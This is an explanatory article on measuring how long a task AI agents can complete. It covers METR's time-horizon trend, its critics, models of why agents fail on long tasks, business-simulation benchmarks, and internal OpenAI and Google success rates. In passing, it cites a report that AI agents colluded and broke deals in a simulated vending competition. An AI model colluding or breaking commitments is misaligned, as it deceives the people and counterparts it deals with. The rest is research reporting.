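Kwa and colleagues also tried their method on SWE-bench Verified, where horizons doubled about every 70 days, about half the 143 days that METR's own tasks gave for 2024. The benchmark's task lengths are annotators' estimates for an engineer who already knows the code, rather than measured times. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these estimates are too low, particularly for the easier tasks, which would make the range of task lengths look wider and progress look faster.

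METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exactly known. In November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how errors in those times affect the results by allowing the times to vary. ErnestScribbler is a pseudonymous LessWrong author who used AI to write nearly all the code for the analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. An error as large as the typical difference between people, applied to all tasks, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

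The reanalysis also counts people's failed attempts, which METR's averages ignore. In the 2025 paper, people succeeded in only 286 of the 558 attempts on tasks other than the very short ones. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that, so leaving the attempt out makes the task look quicker than it is. Including such attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Leaving them out therefore understates what the models can do, unlike the comparison with newcomers to the code, which overstates it.

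METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If so, the measured times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without data on which person did which task.

Extrapolations of the trend depend more on the doubling time than on the starting level. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the level is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the forecast by about five months if the horizon doubles every four months. Getting from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings, which is 15 months at four months each but over two years at 207 days each. Kwa and colleagues expected a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031, based on their slower trend. Doubling every four months from Opus 4.6 would give about May 2027. Both forecasts assume that the trend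 continues.

### Is every doubling the same size?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Gregory Lewis's general doubts about the units of AI capability apply here, and Nguyen and Fithian put the assumption to a test. They replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces:

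$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t).$$

Each model has its own ability $\alpha$, but all models share the same curve $f$, which never falls. A second version, based on the item-response methods used in educational testing, also estimates a separate difficulty for each task and allows for similarities between related tasks. Nguyen and Fithian fitted both versions to most of the groups of related tasks and used them to predict the results on the rest. Both versions did better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures.

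They found that difficulty for an AI hardly changes across tasks that take a person between two and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task is not much harder than a three-minute one, though it is nearly seven times as long. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly in a straight line. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

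This mainly affects models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4. Newer models have horizons of hours, where the straight line fits reasonably well. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their estimates of the models' underlying ability, on a suitable scale, rise almost exactly as METR's horizons do. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its task lengths are inaccurate.

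The finding is more worrying for forecasts. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising in a straight line for tasks longer than 30 hours. If it flattens again, horizons could rise sharply with little improvement in the models. If it rises more steeply, horizons could stall even as the models keep improving.

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The curves match past data about equally well but give very different forecasts. A steady doubling time describes the record well, but these data alone don't justify assuming it will continue.

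### Do other kinds of task show the same growth?

In July 2025, METR applied the method to nine benchmarks. In mathematics, science questions and programming, horizons mostly ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

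The comparison suggests that growth is also rapid on tasks other than METR's, but that the length of task an AI can finish depends heavily on the kind of work. Nathan Witkin rejects the first conclusion in a comment at Transformer. He argues that many of the human times in the other benchmarks are guesses, that the tasks are just as artificial, and that AI companies train for all of them. If the benchmarks share the same faults, their agreement is little extra evidence. He is right that they aren't independent, but shared faults don't easily explain why driving and computer use gave such different results.

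The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of hacking tasks that AI can finish. In May 2026, it reported that recent models were ahead of its earlier trend. It also fitted a trend to METR's 80% horizons, which gave a doubling time of 4.2 months.

Epoch AI warns that the faster progress it found was mostly in programming and mathematics, and may not extend to fields where answers are harder to check.

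In some fields, the time a task takes people may not be a useful measure at all. METR found that it hardly predicted whether models could answer questions about videos. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time only weakly predicted AI success on a broad range of economically relevant work. On METR's software tasks, by contrast, the logarithm of human time accounts for 83% of the variation in average success.

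In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus objected in 2025 that the whole approach is flawed because human time is a strange measure of difficulty for a machine. One of METR's tasks, writing code to match payments across currencies and time zones, has 3,000 words of instructions and took experts nearly 24 hours on average. A task can take a person that long because it requires hard thinking or because there is a lot of code to type, and typing takes a language model very little time. For software, the strong correlation between human time and difficulty for AI models addresses much of this objection, but the objection still holds in fields where the correlation is weak.

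*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculates models' time horizons on a collection of mathematical programming problems. It finds that the horizons rank the models sensibly but depend on the people used for comparison, the kind of problem and the mix of attempts. A model therefore has a separate time horizon for each set of tasks.

### What a 12-hour horizon means

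When a model has a 12-hour horizon, the 12 hours are the time a person would need for the task, though they are often misread as the time the model can work alone. METR's calculation ignores how long the model takes, which might be a few minutes. Running an agent unattended for a week would not lengthen its horizon if it accomplished nothing.

The tasks are self-contained, come with full instructions and have results that a program can mark, so the figure does not mean that a model can do half of everything a professional does in 12 hours. Lee notes that in most workplaces, tasks depend on other people and other tasks, and the goal can change along the way. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the method that March, acknowledged that models could not reliably handle even the work of a remote executive assistant, though their horizons were then approaching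 an hour.

A horizon does not convert directly into time saved either. To calculate how much a model speeds people up, METR would need detailed records of how they work with it, such as screen recordings. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data, such as the success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), to calculate horizons for real tasks inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that they are far shorter than the horizons measured on tests.

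For software tasks, the measure is still good evidence that success extends from short tasks to longer ones. In 2023, the best model failed at most tasks that took people more than a few minutes. By early 2026, the best models completed many that took a working day or more. The horizon rose from four minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a factor of 180, and no plausible error in the human times could explain a rise that large. Even the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 hours, is about 80 times GPT-4's horizon.

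The chemist's eight-month project would take about 1,300 working hours, more than 40 times as long as the longest task in Time Horizon 1.1. A curve extended that far would describe a 1,300-hour programming task with full instructions and automatic marking. Her project has neither, and in METR's November update, models did much worse on the tasks that required judgement. Whether the trend applies to work like hers depends partly on why models fail more often as tasks get longer.

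## Why might an AI that succeeds at short tasks fail at long ones?

Longer tasks offer more chances to go wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake, it completes $n$ steps correctly with probability $p^n$. At 99% accuracy per step, it would complete a 100-step task in only about 37% of attempts. Raising the accuracy to 99.9% per step would increase that to about 90%.

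If a model has the same independent chance $p$ of getting each step right, and any error fails the task, it will complete tasks of $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ steps half the time. That is about 69 steps when $p$ is 99% and 693 when $p$ is 99.9%. The better model can therefore do tasks ten times as long, even though it would score less than one point higher on a test of single steps, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide.

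Sinha and colleagues use this calculation to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. If developers keep halving a model's error rate, its accuracy rises by less and less, from 99% to 99.5% and then 99.75%, but the length of task it can finish doubles each time. The same arithmetic supports the critics, because a model that scores 99% on a short test would almost certainly fail at 1,000 dependent steps.

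### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's results, counting minutes of human working time instead of steps. His model assumes a constant hazard, which means that an agent that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in any given minute of the task. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

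$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

where $h$ is both its 50% horizon and its half-life, as with a radioactive atom. The model explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't simply do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or about 32%, of the 50% horizon. METR's first results for three models allow a check:

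| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon from METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |

Estimates for single models are noisy, but all three predictions are too high, and the one for Opus 4.5 is more than three times the estimate.

One possible explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard for this view, after another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

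$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the timescale and $k$ sets how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if $k$ is 1, falls if $k$ is smaller and rises if it is larger. The fitted $k$ was about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. A $k$ of 0.6 makes the 80% horizon about 15% of the 50% horizon, which is close to GPT-5's ratio of 18%. Opus 4.5's ratio of 9% would require a $k$ of about 0.48, but its fitted value was similar to the other models', which puzzled Ord.

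The other explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the rest. Averaged over both kinds, its 50% horizon is about 3 hours 14 minutes and its 80% horizon is 41 minutes, or 21% of that, even though its hazard is constant during each task. The success rate falls slowly at long lengths because the model fails most of the hard tasks, so its remaining successes come mostly from the easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

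Models find some tasks of a given length far easier than others, which is almost certainly part of the reason for the misfit. The flattening of METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.5 also lowers the model's 80% horizon.

We can't tell from the horizon curve alone which explanation is right. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any METR-style curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or even a rising one.

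Repeated runs give more information about whether an agent's hazard, its chance of failing in the next minute if it hasn't failed yet, changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a two-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a four-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard rises, succeeding at the four-hour task is less likely. In Zhao's analysis of METR's data, the typical leading model was about as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at a task 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, which suggests a rising hazard. But on the newer set of tasks, the evidence became inconclusive for every leading model when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The same pattern would appear if longer tasks were harder per minute of human work, so it is unclear whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

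The choice of curve matters a great deal for work that needs high reliability. For an AI with a 12-hour horizon at 50%, the half-life model implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while a Weibull curve with a $k$ of 0.6 implies 37 seconds. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues studied the error rate directly with their running-total task, which requires no planning. When models didn't write out their reasoning, their accuracy on each turn fell as the run went on. The cause could have been the growing amount of text or the models' own earlier mistakes.

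To separate the two, the researchers rewrote each model's history so that a chosen share of its earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, the largest models were still almost perfect, so the length of the text alone did them little harm. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell even for the largest models, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A likely reason is that training teaches a model to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so a model given a text full of mistakes tends to make more.

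Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations, or the harness may have helped by removing their old reasoning from the history. Asking models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

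The researchers also measured how many steps a model could carry out in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If steps were independent, GPT-5 would need to get about 99.99% of them right and Claude 4 Sonnet about 99.95%. That difference of 0.04 percentage points would account for GPT-5 completing about five times as many steps.

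Adding numbers is much simpler than running a project, and the task gives no credit for correcting a mistake. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) splits execution into three parts: recognising records the model has seen before, processing the current record, and keeping a count. In longer runs, models made more errors in recognising old records, mainly when the earlier copy was far back, but their counts stayed correct. Adding a block of irrelevant text before each step made the count fail in every run. Listing the codes the model had already seen only partly reduced the recognition errors.

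### Noticing and repairing mistakes

Real tasks often let an agent fix its mistakes. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$ and repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes before they do harm, the chance of a lasting error at each step falls from $1-p$ to $(1-p)(1-r)$. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine mistakes in ten does as well as one that gets 99.9% right and repairs none.

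Current agents repair a substantial share of their mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made while browsing the web or using desktop software. The agents fixed 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. On desktop tasks, three models fixed between 46% and 66% of their errors. GPT-5 fixed 33% on web tasks, where it used a different harness. In the calculation above, repairing 52% of mistakes would raise the length of task that an agent completes half the time from 69 steps to about 143. These models date from before mid-2026, and newer ones may do better.

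The errors that remain are often hard to see. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced each of 619 failed runs by six agents on long computer tasks to the first mistake that the agent never undid. In one case, Kimi K3 had to repeat a customer's usual order from a salad restaurant. It failed to open his order history at step 3, carried on, and at step 43 wrongly reported that it had finished. Across the failures, the median gap between the mistake and the first clear sign of it was 17 steps. The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so by the time the problem became visible, the evidence was often gone or about to disappear.

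Hu and colleagues then had agents take over at various points after the mistake, without telling them that anything was wrong. No agent noticed more than 44% of the errors from any starting point. No agent finished more than 25.5% of the tasks, even though a task counted as finished if any of three attempts succeeded. Kimi K3 completed 66.9% of a related set of tasks from a clean start but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs.

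These rates don't apply to mistakes in general, because the study started from failed runs and so left out mistakes that agents had already repaired. Together with Duan and colleagues' results, the rates suggest that agents quickly fix many obvious slips but often miss the mistakes that spoil a long task. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found the same weakness by tampering with agents' tools. Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an error, but in 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Prompting agents to check every result did not close the gap between the error trials and the wrong-value trials.

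Errors are also harder to locate in long runs. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models reviewed records of other agents' work. On the longest records, the models' ability to find the first error fell more than their ability to judge individual steps.

Training can make a model better at repairing errors. Hu and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 8,577 examples in which an agent had recovered from a mistake and a program had confirmed the final result. The share of errors the model noticed rose from 19.9% to 35.2%, and its success rate on tasks it started from scratch rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. This method needs a way to confirm that the recovery worked, and the chemist would not have one in the second week of her project.

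### Keeping track and learning from experience

Over a project of several months, an agent also has to remember its goal and what it has found. *YC-Bench* (2026) tests this by having an agent run a simulated start-up for a year. The agent sees only the last 20 turns, so it loses anything older that it hasn't written in a notepad. Some clients try to cheat the company, and agents that don't record who those clients are repeat the same costly mistake.

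Better harnesses can solve part of this problem. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's score jumped once the harness let it keep its earlier reasoning. But an agent with perfect notes may not become more skilled. After six months, the chemist will probably be better at guessing which compounds are worth trying, and she could not write down everything behind those guesses. A language model's trained network normally stays fixed while it works, so whatever it learns has to fit in its notes or the text it is processing.

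*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) argues that long tasks are the real test of learning. An ordinary benchmark measures what a model can do at release, while a long task also measures how much it improves as it works. According to this survey, once notes and context reach their limits, further progress has to come from the design of the model itself. The obvious alternative is to retrain the model on its new experience, but according to Nguyen, studies regularly find that networks retrained on new data lose much of what they had learned.

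There is some evidence that fixed models learn within a single task. Duan and colleagues found that agents that had repaired one error could be better at repairing later errors of the same type. This correlation could partly reflect that some types of error are easier to fix than others. Epoch AI suggests a better test, in which a model plays a card game such as Magic: The Gathering many times in a row, since people get good at such games through repeated play. Its article describes the evidence on whether AI can do this as negative but "surprisingly patchy".

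The case that notes are enough is fairly strong for lessons people can state, such as which client not to trust, but much weaker for skills they develop through practice and can't easily explain.

### Planning when feedback is late

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, examined how the reasons for failure change as tasks get longer. They lengthened tasks in four fields, including databases and simulated robots, by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs and relied mostly on a judge model to identify the causes of failure. As tasks grew longer, bad plans and forgotten instructions became the main causes. A typical planning error was deleting a database backup before the data had finished copying.

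Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone will not be enough. Planning errors account for a larger share of failures on long tasks, but that does not show that better models make just as many planning errors. The models in the study were versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, both from 2025. Comparing several generations of models on the same tasks would be a more direct test.

Simulated businesses test planning over longer periods, where the results of decisions arrive late. In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), an agent runs an online shop for 365 simulated days, starting with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit. It pays the supplier as soon as a customer orders but receives the customer's money later, and returns and bad reviews also take time to appear. The study ran eight models in two harnesses. ReAct is a minimal harness, while Hermes adds tools for planning,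 memory and running code.

| Operator | Final net assets (yuan) | Orders | Profit margin | Decision periods with any action, least active 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 217,610 | 9,442 | 35.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59,460 | 1,929 | 46.9% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52,930 | 3,251 | 40.2% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40,890 | 996 | 51.3% | 99.4% |
| Fixed rules | 24,480 | 1,605 | 40.3% | 100% |

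The best AI result was 27.3% of the average for three people who had never run an online shop. Ten of the 16 combinations of model and harness did beat the fixed rules.

The agents seem to have fallen short because they kept their shops small and profitable when much larger ones were possible, not because small mistakes accumulated. Qwen3.7-Max earned a higher margin than the people did and received customer ratings almost as good, but the people sold about five times as many orders. Inactivity may explain part of the difference, since Qwen3.7-Max did nothing in most of its decision periods during its quietest month. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct was active almost throughout and sold even less.

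*CEO-Bench*, the start-up simulation by Chen and colleagues, shows a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.8 explored many options early on but became more passive once it had built up some cash, and it later lost all its customers. Claude Fable 5 had fewer customers at first but kept adjusting its strategy and did not lose them all.

These simulations have limits. The human comparison group had only three people, and GPT-6 Astra and other newer models may do better. Results also depend on the harness. The same models finished MerchantBench with 53% more assets on average when run with Hermes instead of ReAct, but this closed only a small part of the gap with people.

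Results look better in a simpler business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and must deal with failed deliveries and dishonest suppliers. In a competitive version, Claude Opus 5 ended the year with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). So models can keep a simple business going for a long time. But the balance doesn't show how much a good manager would have made. Chen and colleagues also warn that a supplier played by a language model in the Vending-Bench tests can reward an agent for unrealistic promises.

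### Which obstacles will better reliability remove?

People who expect steady progress can point to weaknesses that have already shrunk. Written reasoning removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues read records of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that didn't work. Epoch AI's article predicts that models will increasingly catch their own mistakes during larger tasks. On this view, models that seem unable to plan are mostly making bad decisions at a high rate, and that rate will fall as other error rates have.

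Sceptics can reply that these improvements came where mistakes were easy to detect. Kwa and colleagues also noticed that agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or they had to seek out information. *The Horizon Gap*, the survey by Chen and colleagues, reports that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without an outside signal, and that trying to do so can make it worse. Nguyen reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, goes further, saying that current systems cannot plan or reason well. As a general claim, that is hard to reconcile with these systems' recent results in mathematics, but it is more plausible for plans whose results take months to arrive.

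Simple slips in execution are the obstacle most likely to shrink as models improve, because developers can check individual steps and train models on huge numbers of them. Even small gains in accuracy per step let a model finish longer tasks. Forgetting is largely a problem of harnesses and context, and both are improving quickly. Silent errors are harder to fix, but the results of recovery training suggest that models can learn to notice more of them when a program can verify the outcome.

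Planning with late feedback is much less certain. Developers could train models in simulated businesses, where a year passes in hours and the final balance gives a clear score. That may well close much of the gap in MerchantBench. But a simulator has to contain the rules of the thing it simulates, and nobody can write an accurate one for a catalyst whose chemistry is still unknown. Progress on the chemist's project would then require either that judgement learned in simulations transfers to the laboratory or that models can learn from a few slow results as they work. Making individual steps more reliable would help with either, but would not be enough to achieve it.

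## Do results on long test tasks carry over to real work?

External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the test, for example in paid work. A model can legitimately score well on METR's longest tasks and still fail at a job of the same length if the job is hard in ways the tasks are not.

METR's 2025 paper listed five differences between its test tasks and real work, which Witkin quotes in criticising the paper. A program marks every test task, so none depends much on judging what a good result would be. The agent works alone and rarely has to conserve a limited resource. A single mistake rarely ruins the task, and the agent's surroundings hardly change unless it changes them. Lee adds that workers sometimes have to find out what needs doing, and that people may disagree about whether they did it well.

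The chemist faces most of these difficulties. Her employer wants a cheaper catalyst but hasn't said how much speed it would give up for a lower price. A colleague knows that one supplier's reagent is unreliable but has never written it down. If she contaminates the last of an expensive sample, she can't restore it the way a programmer can restore an earlier version of a file.

METR's researchers divided such differences into 16 "messiness" factors and used them to rate every task that takes a person a minute or more. No model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. The low success rate is a good reason to doubt that the published horizons applied to ordinary work. But Kwa and colleagues also found that models were improving at a similar rate on the messier and the cleaner tasks. Even the messiest tasks had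 automatic marking, however, so the comparison leaves out much of what makes real work messy.

### What OpenAI and Google found on their own work

A more direct check is how well agents do on tasks that employees give them from their own jobs. OpenAI and Google have both published success rates by task length for such work inside their companies.

OpenAI's September 2026 report covers researchers' sessions with coding agents from January to July. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose, but in the last six months, over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

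OpenAI's November report used a revised method and gave rates for tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. The rates below come from OpenAI's report, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

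| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

This order would be surprising if agents did best on work that a program can check. Code for serving models is easier to test than a message to a colleague, yet agents failed at it three times out of four. One possible reason is that an imperfect answer can still be useful, while a change to a large system has to work with everything around it. Task length may also matter, since checking on a training run probably takes less time than building an environment for one. Udinmwen also reports that seemingly finished work can need substantial correction.

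Google published a similar chart when it announced Gemini 4 Argon, but it covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but it finds that agents are automating some components of the work, with people still involved.

### How large is the gap between tests and company work?

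In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares these company figures with what benchmark trends imply. He reads the figures as showing that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. To estimate the same horizon from benchmarks, he uses a rule of thumb that it doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Extending the rule to recent models gives roughly six hours, 41 times Google's figure, and nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's.

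Those six and nine hours are extrapolations, not METR measurements. The latest point on the METR chart that Naam discusses, from early 2026, is an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Using four hours instead would make the gaps 27-fold and 15-fold, although by the autumn the companies were probably using more capable models than Mythos Preview.

Naam got the 16 minutes by raising OpenAI's own figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. This adjustment favours the agents, so it cannot have created the gap.

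Part of the gap may come from METR's use of newcomers to the code, who take longer than a company's own researchers would. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten, which would leave gaps of about three and four times. But the correction applies only if OpenAI's classifier estimated times for an insider, and the September report describes them only as the time a human would take. If the estimates were for a newcomer, no correction is needed. At one doubling every four months, a threefold gap puts company work about six months behind the tests, and a 33-fold gap puts it 20 months behind.

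OpenAI's September success rates could be too high or too low because they leave out every task whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If agents succeed at 40 tasks in 100, fail at 40 and have unclear outcomes on 20, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The excluded tasks are also likely to be hard to grade, and benchmarks leave out such tasks too.

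The November rates count only unaided successes. Agents in METR's tests also get no help, but they start with full instructions. A researcher may type one vague line, expecting to clarify it later. If the agent needs that clarification, its work doesn't count as an unaided success, even though it may have saved her most of an afternoon.

Researchers also choose which jobs to delegate, and OpenAI warns that changes in these choices may explain some of the improvement since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of serving-code jobs. If staff give them equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 52%. If monitoring grows to 70% of the jobs, the overall rate rises to about 63% with no change in the agents. Changes in delegation can also make agents' improvement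 look smaller than it is, because people who come to trust an agent may give it harder jobs of the same length.

In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, and people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue. The success rates therefore describe the parts of research that staff were willing to hand over, and they probably overstate how well agents would do the whole job.

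### Why the choice of 80% matters

Naam also argues that company results are improving much more slowly than forecasts predicted, and that the gap is widening. This conclusion depends heavily on the success rate he chose.

OpenAI's two November bands are one doubling apart, so the slope of a METR-style curve through the October rates is

$$\beta = \ln\frac{0.46}{0.54}-\ln\frac{0.35}{0.65}\approx 0.46.$$

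If we place each band at its geometric middle, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, we can then calculate a horizon for any success rate. The same calculation for March gives a steeper curve, with a slope of 0.69.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

By this rough estimate, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon barely moved. The 80% figures are uncertain because they come from extending a line through two points to much shorter tasks. Rounding in the published percentages alone could put the October figure anywhere between about 12 and 21 minutes. Naam worked from charts that cover more task lengths, and the slow growth he found at 80% may well be real. But that wouldn't show that agents have made little progress on long tasks at work.

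Real requests can lower an agent's 80% horizon in a way that test tasks don't, because some may be impossible as stated. If 15% of requests are impossible, whatever their length, an agent must succeed at 94% of the rest to succeed at 80% overall. On the curve from METR's first results for GPT-5, such requests would cut its 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than five, but its 50% horizon only from 137 minutes to about 88. Naam is therefore right to allow for impossible requests at OpenAI, but a small error in that allowance could make his answer several times too high or too low. He describes no such allowance for Google.

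An employer may not want to make allowances for ambiguous requests, since they are part of most jobs and a good colleague would ask what they meant. Marcus objects more generally, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that a 50% success rate is no evidence of reliable performance. But such a rate may still be useful if someone can spot the failures quickly. A researcher may gain from delegating a three-hour job if checking it takes two minutes, but not if checking it means redoing the work.

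The company data support Naam's main point that the tasks agents reliably complete at work are much shorter than benchmark trends suggest. His estimates of how many times shorter are much less certain, because they compare an extrapolated time horizon with an adjusted one, and the two scales may measure human time differently.

### Passing the tests and being useful

METR has also checked whether code that passes SWE-bench Verified is good enough to use. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 changes that AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written for three of the benchmark's projects. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that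 passed the benchmark's tests.

Some rejected changes did not work properly or broke other code, and others worked but were poorly written. The automatic score in the study therefore overstated how much of the work was ready to use. But the agents had no chance to receive comments and try again, as human contributors normally do, and they might have done considerably better with a second attempt.

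Usable code still may not save time. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of about five years. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

This result is strong evidence about those programmers and tools, because random assignment rules out the explanation that they used AI on the harder tasks. But they knew their code unusually well, so AI had less to add. A programmer new to a project might have gained from the same tools.

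METR repeated the experiment with later tools, but many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without it. Among the original participants who returned, AI cut the time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For new recruits the estimated saving was 4%, and that interval also included zero. If people held back the tasks on which AI helped most, both estimates are too low. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the new data did not give a reliable estimate of how much.

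OpenAI's employees put a high value on their agents. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The iXBT article describes a survey in which 101 research staff said what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's people or 30% of its computing power. These answers come from people who build the product, and METR's first trial showed that programmers can be wrong about whether AI is helping them. Still, the answers would be hard to explain if the agents failed at every task longer than 16 minutes. But an agent can be very useful to someone who gives it many jobs, discards the failures and makes the difficult decisions themselves.

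### Long projects that agents have finished

Agents have completed some projects far longer than the company success rates would suggest. In MirrorCode, the benchmark in which a model rebuilds a program without seeing its source code, a model rebuilt a program for CommonMark, a set of exact rules for converting lightly marked-up text into web pages. The original has about 16,000 lines of code, and in the Epoch AI podcast, Adamczewski guesses that an experienced engineer without AI would need several weeks to rebuild it. He calls the guess extremely speculative, and nobody has timed a person on the task.

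Agents can keep working on such a task for many times the length of their context window. Adamczewski thinks this works because the task is precisely specified. The program must produce a specific text for each input, and the agent can run the original to settle any doubt. It can always find out how much is left to do.

Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic ran an experiment with a similar structure. He used Claude agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The experiment cost about $20,000 and took weeks of agent time. Adamczewski's impression is that Carlini stopped when progress seemed to stall and the agents were introducing bugs as they tried to make the compiled programs faster.

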